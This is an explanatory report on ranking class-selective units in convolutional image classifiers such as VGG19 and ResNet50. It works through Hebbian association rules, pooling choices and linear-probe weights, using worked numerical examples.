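# Finding class-selective units in image classifiers with Hebbian association

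## What does it mean for a unit inside an image classifier to be selective for a class?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category for it, such as "dog" or "school bus". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the photograph through a stack of layers, each with dozens or hundreds of small pattern-matchers called units. When engineers train the network on labelled photographs, they don't assign a pattern to any particular unit, but some units come to respond more to images of one class than to other images. These units are called class-selective, and researchers look for them because they might explain how the network reaches its answer. One method that takes little computation is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between a unit and a label whenever both are active and produces a ranking of units for each class.

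### From a filter to one number per image

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built a family of networks whose filters cover only 3 × 3 positions. In the first layer, each filter spans three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the 27 products to a constant called the bias. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights, moving the filter one pixel at a time, until it has covered the image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 50,176 activations, which form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs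 and how strongly.

Each filter in the layer produces its own map, or channel. The next layer takes the stack of channels as its input where the first layer took the three colours, so a 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 channels has 576 weights and responds to combinations of earlier patterns. For a unit u, an image x and a position p, the activation is

$$a_u(x,p)=\max\Big(0,\; b_u+\sum_{c}\sum_{d} w_u(c,d)\,z_c(p+d)\Big)$$

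where z_c is the input channel c, d runs over the nine places in the grid, w_u holds the weights and b_u is the bias. A unit, in the sense used from here on, is one such channel: one learned filter applied at every position. Other authors write "cell", "neuron" or "filter" for the same thing.

Units deeper in the stack draw on larger patches of the photograph. Two consecutive 3 × 3 layers cover 5 × 5 pixels, and three cover 7 × 7. Max-pooling layers, which shrink each map by keeping only the largest activation in each small block, widen the patch further. In practice, the patch that affects a unit's activation is smaller than the architecture allows. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it by covering small squares of an image, one at a time, at about 5,000 places and recording how much the activation changed. In the last pooling layer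 of a network for recognising objects, a unit could in principle draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but the average effective width was about 70, which may be enough to cover a dog's head but not the whole dog.

A class label belongs to the whole photograph, while a unit gives a map. To compare the two, a researcher has to collapse the map into one number, the pooled activation, usually by taking the mean or the maximum over all P positions:

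$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} a_u(x,p) \qquad\qquad \text{maximum: } \max_p\, a_u(x,p)$$

Whether we summarize a unit's activation map by its maximum or its mean affects which responses we can tell apart. Take a map of 14 × 14 positions, 196 in all. If a unit has an activation of 49 at four positions and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 49 and its mean is 1. If it has an activation of 1 at every position, its maximum and mean are both 1. Only the maximum distinguishes a small, sharp match from a faint response to the whole background. However, it doesn't measure how much of the picture matched, and one unusual patch is enough to raise it.

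### Inner layers and the output layer

The units in a classifier's last layer differ from the rest because engineers assign each one a class to be selective for. A network for 1,000 classes ends in 1,000 output units, one per class (one for "tiger shark", for example), and a final step called softmax turns their values into probabilities. During training, each photograph comes with a target that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others (a "one-hot" code), and training adjusts the weights to move the outputs towards the target.

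The layers between the image and the output are called inner, or hidden, layers. Their units have no targets of their own. Training changes their weights only to improve the outputs, and many different arrangements of inner units could produce the same outputs. Finding a selective inner unit therefore teaches us something about what training produced, whereas output units are explicitly trained to be selective.

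Output units are also easier for people to interpret than hidden units. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) synthesised pictures that drive a single unit of AlexNet, an influential 2012 classifier, as strongly as possible. They asked volunteers whether the pictures for each unit had an object in common. The volunteers answered yes 71.2 per cent of the time for output units and 21.7 per cent for units of the last convolutional layer. One-hot targets may discourage selective units in the hidden layers. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with a single small hidden layer on artificial patterns. Far fewer perfectly selective hidden units emerged with one-hot outputs than with outputs that spread each class over many units. The experiment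 used neither photographs nor deep networks, so it is a guess whether the result carries over to them.

### VGG19 and ResNet50

VGG19, one of two networks that recur in searches for class-selective units, is the deepest in Simonyan and Zisserman's family. It has 16 convolutional layers, all with 3 × 3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes every value from the previous layer as input and outputs a single number rather than a map. The convolutional layers widen from 64 channels to 512 after successive max-pooling steps, for a total of 5,504 convolutional units. The five max-pooling layers also shrink the maps, so a unit in the last convolutional block responds at 14 × 14 positions.

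*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, introduced ResNet50, which has 49 convolutional layers and one fully connected output layer. After the first layer, the convolutional layers form 16 blocks of three, and a shortcut connection adds each block's input to its result, channel by channel. The widest layers have 2,048 channels, and the convolutional layers have 22,720 units in total, not counting the extra filters that some shortcuts need to match sizes. The shortcuts make units harder to interpret because the activation at the end of a block combines what the block computed with its input, so a selective channel's selectivity may come from an earlier layer. Pooling is simpler because ResNet50 itself averages each of its last 2,048 maps to one number, and the output layer classifies the image from these means.

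Both networks learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They are old for the field but remain common test beds, presumably because they are small, public and already well examined. A typical interpretability paper, *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023), started from ImageNet versions of two smaller relatives, VGG16 and ResNet-18, replaced the 1,000 output units with two, for cats and dogs, and trained on about 20,000 photographs. The networks reached 98.6 and 97.9 per cent accuracy on 5,109 further photographs. In a set-up like this, the inner units mostly took shape while the network was learning ImageNet's much finer classes, so there is no particular reason for any of them to correspond to the single class "dog".

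### One dot per image

Selectivity is easiest to see in a jitterplot, a chart of one unit's activations over a collection of images. Each image is one dot, and its horizontal position shows the unit's activation for that image. The dot's height is arbitrary and only keeps the dots from hiding one another. Black dots can mark images of the class in question, and grey dots all the others.

For a perfectly selective unit, every black dot lies to the right of every grey one, and a single threshold sorts the images without error. Gale and colleagues' 2020 paper reprints such a plot from a different kind of network, a small recurrent one that processes words in sequence and has to hold several in memory. One of the network's units responded more strongly to the letter "j" than to anything else in the set. A unit can also separate a class in the opposite direction, with all the black dots to the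 left. Such units, which the paper calls "selectively off", also appeared in the 2018 experiments. A search for only high activations would miss them.

At the other extreme, an indifferent unit's black dots are scattered among the grey ones with no tendency to either side. Knowing its activation for an image would not help anyone guess the class.

The interesting inner units of image classifiers fall in between. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a VGG16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and hangars. None of its labels was "airplane", yet unit 150 of the last convolutional layer responded strongly to airplanes. The jitterplot shows the unit's maximum activation for 1,000 airplane photographs and 1,000 others, all from ImageNet. The airplane dots are clearly further right,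 but the two groups overlap. In a test against ImageNet's other classes, a threshold at 23.4 gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it) of 85.6 per cent.

The overlap is easier to miss in a unit from one of AlexNet's fully connected layers. Gale and colleagues plotted its activation for 1,241 photographs of Monarch butterflies and for all the other images that the network had classified correctly. Of the 60 images with the highest activations, 59 are Monarchs, so anyone who looked only at those 60 would call it a Monarch unit. But activations for the remaining Monarchs are spread across the entire range, overlapping with those for other images, and the activation is exactly zero for 72 of the Monarchs.

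A jitterplot also depends on which images go into it. The 2018 paper by Gale and colleagues illustrates this with a neuron in a human patient that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown the patient only about 100 images, and a later study estimated that 50 to 150 other images would have driven the same neuron. Similarly, a unit that responds more strongly to every dog than to any cat might respond just as strongly to a wolf or a lawn, but a test with only those two classes would not show this.

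### What counts as an object detector

The perfect jitterplot corresponds to a strict definition of a *localist representation*, a code in which one unit stands for one category. Under this definition, every member of the category activates the unit more than any non-member does. Not all psychologists use this definition. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices*, counts a model as localist for faces, for example, if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. That unit may also respond, less strongly, to similar-looking faces.

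In a *distributed representation*, a pattern across many units represents a category, and each unit helps represent many categories. Some of these units can still be selective. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland argue that using highly selective neurons as evidence for localist codes relies on too narrow a view of what distributed codes can look like.

The term *grandmother cell* began around 1969 as a neuroscientist's joke about a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, Coltheart (2017) reserves the term for units that respond to one particular object or person, and calls a unit for a whole category a gnostic unit. A unit perfectly selective for dogs would therefore be a gnostic unit, though writers on neural networks often call it a grandmother cell.

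*Object detector* is the loosest of these terms. It means a unit that signals the presence of one kind of object, but the criteria differ between studies. Zhou and colleagues showed workers the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked them to name a common theme. They counted the unit as a detector if the theme was an object and more than 75 per cent of the images fitted it. They attributed 15 of the 256 units in one layer of an ImageNet network to dogs. Bau and colleagues compared the region where a unit is most active with the region that the object occupies, and matched the unit to the object when the overlap was at least 4 per cent of the two regions combined. The airplane unit scored 9 per cent. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) also used the images that activated each unit most, and reported highly selective units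 for digital clocks and ladybugs in inner layers.

Gale and colleagues disagreed with these reports, concluding that networks of this type learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. They based this partly on plots of units that earlier work had called bus detectors, in which the activations for buses and other images overlapped heavily. They concede that the dispute is partly about what counts as a detector. By what they consider a moderate standard, a detector needs an activation threshold at which it catches more of the class than it misses and raises fewer false alarms than hits. The dispute is also about evidence, because the images that activate a unit most strongly don't show how it responds to the rest of the class, which a detector would also have to recognize.

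Aguilar-Canto and Calvo (2023) addressed the dispute in *Search of Highly Selective Cells in Convolutional Layers with Hebbian Learning*, using photographs of dogs and cats to look for selective units in VGG19 and ResNet50. The two networks have more than 28,000 convolutional units in total, far too many to inspect a jitterplot of each by eye, so the search needs a score to pick out the units worth plotting.

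## How does a Hebbian rule turn activity into a ranking of units?

Aguilar-Canto and Calvo's search borrows its arithmetic from a theory of how brains learn. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, tried to connect psychology with the physiology of nerve cells, and conceded that physiologists would find the theory "quite speculative". Its best-known proposal concerns two cells, A and B, where A is close enough to excite B. If A repeatedly takes part in firing B, some change in the cells makes A better at firing B. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, quotes the key words, that "A's efficiency, as one of the cells firing B, is increased", and gives the simplest formula for the idea:

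$$\Delta w=\eta\,x\,y$$

Here x is the activity of cell A, y is the activity of cell B, and w is the weight, or strength, of the connection between them. Δw is the change in the weight, and η is a positive constant called the learning rate. If either cell is silent, the product of x and y is zero and the weight stays the same. Hebb described only how connections strengthen. Rules that also weaken them came later, and the difference matters a good deal for ranking units.

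Biologists have since found connections between nerve cells that strengthen and weaken with activity. Aguilar-Canto and Calvo (2022), in *A Hebbian Approach to Non-Spatial Prelinguistic Reasoning*, trace the evidence to experiments by Terje Lømo in 1966 and Timothy Bliss in 1973. Tyulmankov considers these changes undisputed but their connection to learning less certain. The ranking of units uses only the formula, so it doesn't depend on whether the changes are connected to learning.

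### The procedure

To apply the formula to an image classifier, a researcher replaces cell A with a unit of the network and cell B with a class label. The label's activity is 1 when the photograph belongs to the class and 0 when it doesn't. Braun (2020), in *Hebbian models of plasticity*, describes supervised learning in these terms, as plasticity under "externally prescribed activity". Modellers also say that the label is clamped. From here on, u stands for a unit's pooled activation on one photograph, v for the label and α for the learning rate. The procedure for the class "dog" is as follows:

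1. Freeze the network, so that none of its own weights can change, and give every unit an association weight of zero.
2. Present a labelled photograph and pool each unit's activation map to a single number, u.
3. Set v to 1 if the photograph shows a dog and to 0 otherwise.
4. Add αvu to each unit's association weight.
5. After the last photograph, sort the units by weight, with the largest first.

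Each photograph needs to pass through the network only once to cover every unit and class. The procedure keeps one running total for each pair of unit and class, which makes 56,448 totals for the 28,224 convolutional units of VGG19 and ResNet50 and the two classes "dog" and "cat".

In Hebb's proposal, cell A helps to fire cell B. Here, the unit has no effect on the label, which is clamped to 1 because a person tagged the photograph. The weight therefore shows only that the unit and the label were active together, not that the network uses the unit to recognise dogs.

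The arrangement was first used to classify images. Aguilar-Canto and Calvo (2022) describe earlier work in which a convolutional network with fixed weights supplied the features and a final Hebbian layer learned the categories in real time. They built on this to teach a system the names of objects held up to a webcam. In *Comparing the performance of Hebbian against backpropagation learning using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lagani, Falchi and colleagues likewise trained a final layer with what they call a Supervised Hebbian Classifier. These systems use the learned weights to produce an answer, whereas a researcher who wants to rank units reads the weights directly.

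Other research uses Hebbian rules for a harder task, training the filters themselves. In *Hebbian Learning with Gradients*, Miconi (2021) trained a three-layer network this way and tested it on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories. Simple classifiers reached 49.4 per cent accuracy using the first layer's output but only 34.5 per cent using the third layer's. The higher layers had learned larger edges and blobs rather than more complex shapes. Ranking units in a frozen network avoids this problem because ordinary training has already shaped the filters.

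### What the simple rule adds up

The learning rules come from the papers, but the derivations below, which apply them to a label fixed at 1 or 0, are original to this report.

Suppose there are N photographs, of which n belong to the class. Let m₁ be the unit's mean activation on photographs in the class and m₀ its mean on the others. Since v is 0 for every photograph outside the class, those photographs add nothing, and the final weight is

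$$w=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_iu_i=\alpha\,n\,m_1$$

Under the simple rule, a unit's weight is therefore the learning rate α times the number of dog photographs n times the unit's mean activation on them. All units share the same α and n, so sorting by weight is the same as sorting by mean activation on dogs. The order of the photographs doesn't matter because the weight is a sum.

Dividing the weight by αn gives the mean, m₁. This scaled rule leaves the ranking of units for any one class unchanged, but it matters when comparing weights across classes. For example, a unit might have a mean activation of 3 on 1,000 dog images and 5 on 500 cat images. With α set to 1, the simple rule gives it a weight of 3,000 for dogs and 2,500 for cats, so it looks like a dog unit even though it responds more strongly to cats. The scaled rule gives it a weight of 3 for dogs and 5 for cats.

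In models of the brain, when cell B's activity depends on its incoming weights, the simple rule creates a feedback loop in which a stronger weight produces more activity, which strengthens the weight further. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe the result as exponential growth. Clamping the label prevents this because a clamped label doesn't respond to the weights. A second pass through the photographs adds the same amount to each weight as the first did, so after ten passes every weight is ten times as large as after one, and the ranking is the same.

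A harder problem to fix is that cat photographs never affect the dog weights, so a unit that responds strongly to every photograph gets a high weight for both dogs and cats. The Edinburgh slides note that, in general, Hebb's rule is sensitive to the mean when the data don't average to zero. Activations in these networks are never negative, so a unit's activations average to zero only if they are always zero.

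### Subtracting the averages

The covariance rule corrects for this by comparing each activity with its own average before multiplying:

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(v-\bar v)(u-\bar u)$$

Here ū is the unit's mean response over all the photographs, and p, the mean of the labels, is the share of photographs in the class. When a unit responds below its average, the weight falls if the photograph shows a dog and rises if it shows a cat, since both brackets are negative for a cat. Adam Mickiewicz University's course notes, *Hebbian Learning*, present this ability to weaken connections as the rule's improvement on Hebb's.

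To find the total, note that the overall mean is a mixture of the two class means, ū = pm₁ + (1−p)m₀. The average change per photograph is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i-p)(u_i-\bar u)=p\,m_1-p\,\bar u=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$$

if α is 1. The factor p(1−p) is the same for every unit, so the covariance rule ranks units by the difference between their mean activations in and outside the class. With equal numbers of dogs and cats the factor is 0.25. For one class in a thousand it is about 0.001, which makes the weights small without changing their order.

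Subtracting one of the two averages is enough. Braun gives two forms with a single threshold θ, (v − θᵥ)u and v(u − θᵤ). If the thresholds equal the averages, both forms add up to the same total as the full covariance rule, although their individual steps differ. The second form changes the weight only when a dog appears, and the cats affect the total through the unit's average. In either form, the researcher has to know the average before starting or keep enough running totals to subtract it at the end. If the researcher instead updates the average along the way, the result depends on the order of the photographs.

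The covariance rule also finds units that switch off for a class. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 on every dog and 5 on every cat. The simple rule gives it a weight of zero for dogs, the same as a unit that never responds. The covariance rule puts it at the bottom of the dog ranking because its mean difference is −5. With only two classes, the cat ranking is the dog ranking in reverse.

### Four units, three winners

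Each rule can rank a different unit first. The table gives invented activations for four units on four dog photographs and four cat photographs. The learning rate is 1, and the covariance column shows the mean difference, without the shared factor.

| Unit | Dogs | Cats | Simple rule | Covariance rule | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8, 9, 8, 9 | **34** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5, 4, 6, 5 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.94 |
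| C | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | **1** |
| D | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | **5** | 0.38 |

Under the simple rule, unit B's weight rises from 0 to 5, 9, 15 and 20 as the four dogs appear, then stays at 20 while the cats are shown. Unit A's weight reaches 34 in the same way, and A ranks first because it is active all the time. Its weight would also reach 34 for cats, and its activation doesn't help tell the two animals apart.

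The covariance rule moves A from first place to last because A's mean is 8.5 on both dogs and cats, a difference of zero. D now ranks first, with a mean of 5 on dogs and 0 on cats. But D responds to only one of the four dog photographs, so a person who used it to find dogs would miss the other three. It still ranks first because one very large response can produce the same mean as four moderate ones.

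Correlation puts C first. To calculate it, a researcher divides the mean difference by the unit's standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely its activations spread over all the photographs:

$$r=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma}$$

This is equivalent to dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation and then applying the covariance rule, apart from a factor that all units share. D's single response of 20 raises its mean difference but also raises its standard deviation to 6.6, so its correlation drops to 0.38. C never varies within either class, so its correlation is 1. B's means are twice as far apart as C's, but its responses vary from dog to dog and from cat to cat, so its correlation is slightly below 1.

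Units B and C both meet the strict localist test from the previous section. For example, B's weakest response to a dog is 4, and its strongest response to a cat is 2. Correlation ranks C above B, while the covariance rule ranks D above both. A search for the most selective unit should return B or C, but neither of the two Hebbian rules in the table ranks either unit first.

### Oja's rule and the BCM rule

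Two further rules, both from 1982, were attempts to stop the weights from growing without limit. Oja's rule subtracts a penalty that increases with the weight:

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(vu-\beta v^2w)$$

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In the rule's usual setting, the cell's activity v depends on its weights, and the rule finds patterns in the inputs without labels. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints* (2024) describes how rules in this family converge to the main directions in which the inputs vary together.

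With a clamped label the rule does something much simpler. For a cat, v is 0 and the weight doesn't change. For a dog, v is 1 and the change is α(u − βw). The weight stops moving, on average, when βw equals the mean activation on dogs, so it settles at

$$w^*=\frac{m_1}{\beta}$$

This gives the same ranking as the simple rule, with the class size already divided out, so unit A would still come first. Grossberg's closely related instar rule, which Miconi gives as a change proportional to y(x − w), is identical to Oja's rule with β = 1 when the label is clamped.

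With a constant learning rate α, the weight never fully settles, because each new dog moves it, and recent photographs affect it more than earlier ones. If α is 0.1, β is 1 and the researcher shows the four dogs once in the order of the table, unit B's weight ends at 1.73 and unit D's at 1.46. Moving the first dog to the end of the sequence leaves B at 1.73 but raises D to 2.00, so D now ranks above B. Shuffling the photographs over many passes with a small α makes this effect negligible. The effect disappears if the learning rate for the t-th dog is 1/(βt), since the weight is then exactly the running mean divided by β.

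The BCM rule takes its name from Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro. It uses a sliding threshold, θ, to decide whether activity strengthens or weakens a connection. In steps, one per photograph, the version that Aguilar-Canto and Calvo give in 2022 becomes

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,vu(v-\theta),\qquad \Delta\theta=\gamma\,(v^2-\theta)$$

where γ sets how quickly the threshold moves. In the brain model, a cell with activity below the threshold loses connection strength. A clamped label never produces this case. When v is 0 the weight doesn't change, and when v is 1 the threshold is at most 1, provided that it started between 0 and 1 and γ is no greater than 1. So the weight can only rise or stay where it is.

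The threshold is also the same for every unit, since it moves towards 1 after each dog and towards 0 after each cat. If the photographs arrive in random order and γ is small, the threshold stays close to p, and the final weight is roughly α(1−p)nm₁. This is proportional to the simple rule's total, so the BCM rule doesn't correct for an always-active unit either, even though, like the covariance rule, it has a threshold.

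When photographs of one class come in a block, the BCM rule gives the earlier ones more weight, the reverse of Oja's rule. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold that starts at zero, four dogs in a row get multipliers of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If α is 1, unit D scores 20 when its one effective photograph comes first, ahead of A at 16.25, but only 2.5 when that photograph comes last. Alternating dogs and cats makes the dogs' multipliers much more even, at 1, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.67.

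### Using the weights to classify photographs

Class size doesn't affect the ranking of units within a class, but it can cause errors in a classifier that uses the same weights. To classify a new photograph, a Hebbian layer can multiply each unit's activation by its weight for a class, add up the products, and pick the class with the highest total. Suppose a face-recognition network has two units, with mean activations of 3 and 1 for Anna and 1 and 3 for Ben. The training set has 20 photographs of Anna and 10 of Ben, so the simple rule gives Anna weights of 60 and 20 and Ben weights of 10 and 30. A new photograph of Ben produces activations of 1 and 3. Anna's total is 120 and Ben's is 100, so the layer wrongly picks Anna. If we divide each person's weights by their number of training photographs, the totals become 6 for Anna and 10 for Ben, and the layer correctly picks Ben.

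Units that respond to everything are little help to a classifier because they raise the total for every class. In *Associative Interpretability of Hidden Semantics with Contrastiveness Operators in Face Classification Tasks*, Aguilar Canto, García Vázquez and colleagues (2024) started with Hebbian associations and added "contrastiveness operators", which select units strongly linked to only one class. This step should remove units like Unit A, which has 34 for both dogs and cats. The researchers then classified faces by summing the outputs of the remaining units. With fewer units, they came close to the results of a baseline trained with Adam, a widely used algorithm that adjusts weights step by step to reduce a classifier's errors. This suggests that raw Hebbian weights need correcting, and that comparing them across classes provides at least part of the correction. However, a group of units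 can classify well together even if none of them is very selective, so the accuracy is only indirect evidence about individual units.

### Scale, pooling and layers

A unit's scale can determine its rank even when it has no effect on the network's output. In VGG19, multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 would make that unit's activations 10 times as large, and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 would then leave the network's answers unchanged. If this were done to unit C, its activation on each dog would be 20. Its simple total would rise from 8 to 80 and its mean difference from 2 to 20, putting it at the top of both rankings. Its correlation would still be 1. CCMAS, a selectivity measure that divides the mean difference by the sum of the two means, is also unaffected by scale.

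Correlation is therefore the safer choice for comparing units of different scales, but it ignores how strongly a unit responds. A unit with an activation of 0.002 on every dog and 0 on every cat also has a correlation of 1, even though such a faint response may have little influence on later layers. A real search also needs far more than eight photographs, because with so few, unrelated units can appear selective by chance. There are 70 ways to choose four photographs out of eight, so a unit with no connection to dogs has a 1 in 70 chance of responding more to all four dogs than to any cat, ignoring ties. If all 28,224 units of the two networks were unrelated to dogs, about 400 could be expected to do this by chance.

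Pooling also affects the ranking. For example, one unit might respond to dogs' noses, with an activation of 20 at four of its 196 positions when a dog is present and zero otherwise. Another might respond to grass, with an activation of 1 everywhere in the dog photographs, which were taken outdoors, and 0.5 everywhere in the cat photographs. With mean pooling, the nose unit's mean difference is 0.41 and the grass unit's is 0.5, so the covariance rule ranks the grass unit first. With maximum pooling, the differences are 20 and 0.5, so the nose unit ranks first. Mean pooling also gives a higher value when the dog is close to the camera and covers more positions.

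As a compromise between the two, Miconi uses a method from earlier work that divides each map into quarters and averages each quarter separately, which keeps some information about location. In a control experiment, he applied this pooling to the first layer of an untrained network with random filters and fitted a linear classifier to the results. It reached 43 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10's ten categories, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. Pooled activations from random filters are therefore associated with class labels, presumably because classes differ in simple properties such as colour and texture. This means some units will top a Hebbian ranking whether or not training made them selective. Ranking the units of the same architecture with random weights would give a baseline for comparison.

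Raw weights are hard to compare across layers for two reasons. Activations may be much larger in one layer than in another, so a single list sorted by raw weight can fill up with units from the layer with the largest values. The number of positions also changes with depth. In VGG19, maximum pooling takes the largest of 50,176 activations in the first layer but the largest of only 196 in the last convolutional block, so a first-layer unit has many more chances to produce one unusually high value. Standardising each unit's activations deals with the first problem, and ranking each layer separately avoids both.

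Even with a fair scale, the top-ranked units probably won't be spread evenly across layers. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) used statistical criteria to identify category-selective units and found that their proportion increased from layer to layer in both a ResNet and a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images together with text. ResNet's shortcuts can also make one channel's association with dogs reappear at the end of later blocks, so the network's ten highest-ranked units may include fewer than ten separate discoveries.

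## How does ranking by association differ from training a classifier?

Instead of using a Hebbian rule, a researcher could rank units with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the label from a frozen network's activations. Training gives the probe one weight per unit, and sorting the units by the size of their weights, usually ignoring the sign, ranks them for the class. This ranking often differs from the one produced by association. An association score measures how much one unit's activation varies with the class, regardless of the other units. A probe's weight depends on the other units too, because it measures what the unit contributes to the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the class. As a result, a unit that carries no information about the class can have one of the largest weights.

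### Learning from errors

For one photograph, the probe multiplies each unit's pooled activation by its weight and adds the products to a constant b:

$$\hat v=b+\sum_j w_j u_j$$

The result is the prediction, which should be close to 1 for a dog and close to 0 for a cat. Here is the simplest rule for training the probe, next to the simple Hebbian rule:

$$\text{Hebbian: }\;\Delta w_j=\alpha\,v\,u_j\qquad\qquad\text{error-driven: }\;\Delta w_j=\alpha\,(v-\hat v)\,u_j$$

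The error-driven rule differs from the Hebbian rule only in that it subtracts the prediction from the label. The weights of the active units therefore rise when the prediction is too low, fall when it is too high, and stay the same when it is correct.

Unit C from the earlier table has an activation of 2 on every dog and 0 on every cat. If it is the probe's only unit, with b fixed at 0 and α at 0.1, the error-driven rule raises its weight from 0 to 0.2, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44 over the first four dogs, because each update removes two-fifths of the remaining error. The weight approaches 0.5, where the prediction is exactly 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and further photographs then change nothing. The Hebbian rule adds 0.2 for every dog, so the weight is 0.8 after four dogs and 8 after forty. It keeps growing after the task is solved because the weight reflects how often and how strongly the unit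 and the label occur together.

In practice, a probe's weights rarely stop changing completely. If no weighted sum predicts every label, individual photographs keep changing the weights, but at the best-fitting weights these changes average to zero. Logistic regression, a common kind of probe, uses the same update but converts the weighted sum into a prediction between 0 and 1. If it can separate the classes perfectly, its predictions approach 1 without reaching it, so the weights keep growing, but more and more slowly, unless the researcher penalises large weights.

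The prediction also makes each unit's weight update depend on the other units. Once a few units predict dogs well, the error is small, so the other units' weights change little, even if those units also follow the class closely. In contrast, a unit's Hebbian update depends only on its own activation and the label.

### From association scores to probe weights

Suppose that we train the probe by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimise the average squared error. At the best weights, the average update is zero for b and for every w. This means that the errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with every unit:

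$$\operatorname{cov}(u_j,\;v-\hat v)=0\quad\text{for every unit } j$$

Let c be the list of covariances between each unit and the label, and let Σ be the matrix of covariances between the units themselves, with cov(uⱼ, uₖ) in row j and column k. Substituting the formula for the prediction gives Σw = c. The two sets of scores are therefore

$$\text{covariance rule: } c\qquad\qquad\text{least-squares probe: } w=\Sigma^{-1}c$$

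Ranking by association and training a probe both start from each unit's covariance with the label. The probe then multiplies these covariances by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the units, which adjusts for how the units vary together.

This adjustment needs a lot of data. Unless there are more photographs than units, the matrix Σ has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels equally well. For the 28,224 convolutional units of VGG19 and ResNet50 together, Σ has about 398 million distinct entries, none of which the covariance rule needs. In practice, researchers train probes in small steps without building the matrix and add a penalty on large weights to select one solution, so the weights depend partly on the penalty.

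### A large weight for an uninformative unit

The rankings can differ with only two units. Let s be a signal that is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and let d be the brightness of the photograph, which is unrelated to the animal. The first unit responds to both, so u₁ = s + d. The second responds only to brightness, so u₂ = d. The table gives invented values for four photographs.

| Photograph | s | d | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ − u₂ |
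|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dim | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, bright | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat, dim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat, bright | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first unit's mean activation is 3 on dogs and 2 on cats, and the second unit's mean is 2 on both. Leaving out the shared factor of 0.25, the covariance rule gives association scores of (1, 0). (The simple Hebbian rule would give 6 and 4.) For the probe,

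$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The brightness unit's weight is equal in size and opposite in sign to the dog unit's, although its activation alone would not help anyone guess the animal. The weight is still useful because the bright cat activates the dog unit, u₁, more than the dim dog does, so a threshold on u₁ alone gets at most three of the four photographs right. Subtracting the brightness unit's activation, u₂, removes the effect of brightness, and all four photographs can then be classified correctly.

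Statisticians call a variable like u₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model that predicts the disease may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. For image classifiers, the paper suggests lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the main one as possible suppressors.

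A suppressor can have a positive weight, so a weight's sign doesn't reliably identify one. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed an example with two channels of brain data and two experimental conditions. The average of the first channel differed between the conditions, while the average of the second was the same in both. The best linear classifier gave the uninformative second channel a positive weight twice as large as the first channel's. The correlation with the condition was 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for their weighted sum. Haufe and colleagues point out that two non-zero weights imply only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

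### Patterns and filters

Haufe and colleagues wrote for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and then read the weights as a map of the brain. They call the weights an *extraction filter* (unrelated to a convolutional filter) because they extract a signal from the data. Engineers need this filter to build a device that decodes a paralysed patient's intentions. An *activation pattern* records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, since a classifier might assign a large weight to tissue that has no part in the function in question.

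To convert the weights into a pattern, we multiply them by the covariance matrix of the data. For a least-squares probe, this cancels the inverse in the formula above: Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹c = c. The resulting pattern therefore matches the covariance rule's scores up to a constant factor, and we can compute those scores without training a probe. Haufe and colleagues note that the match is no longer exact when the training penalises large weights or minimises something other than squared error.

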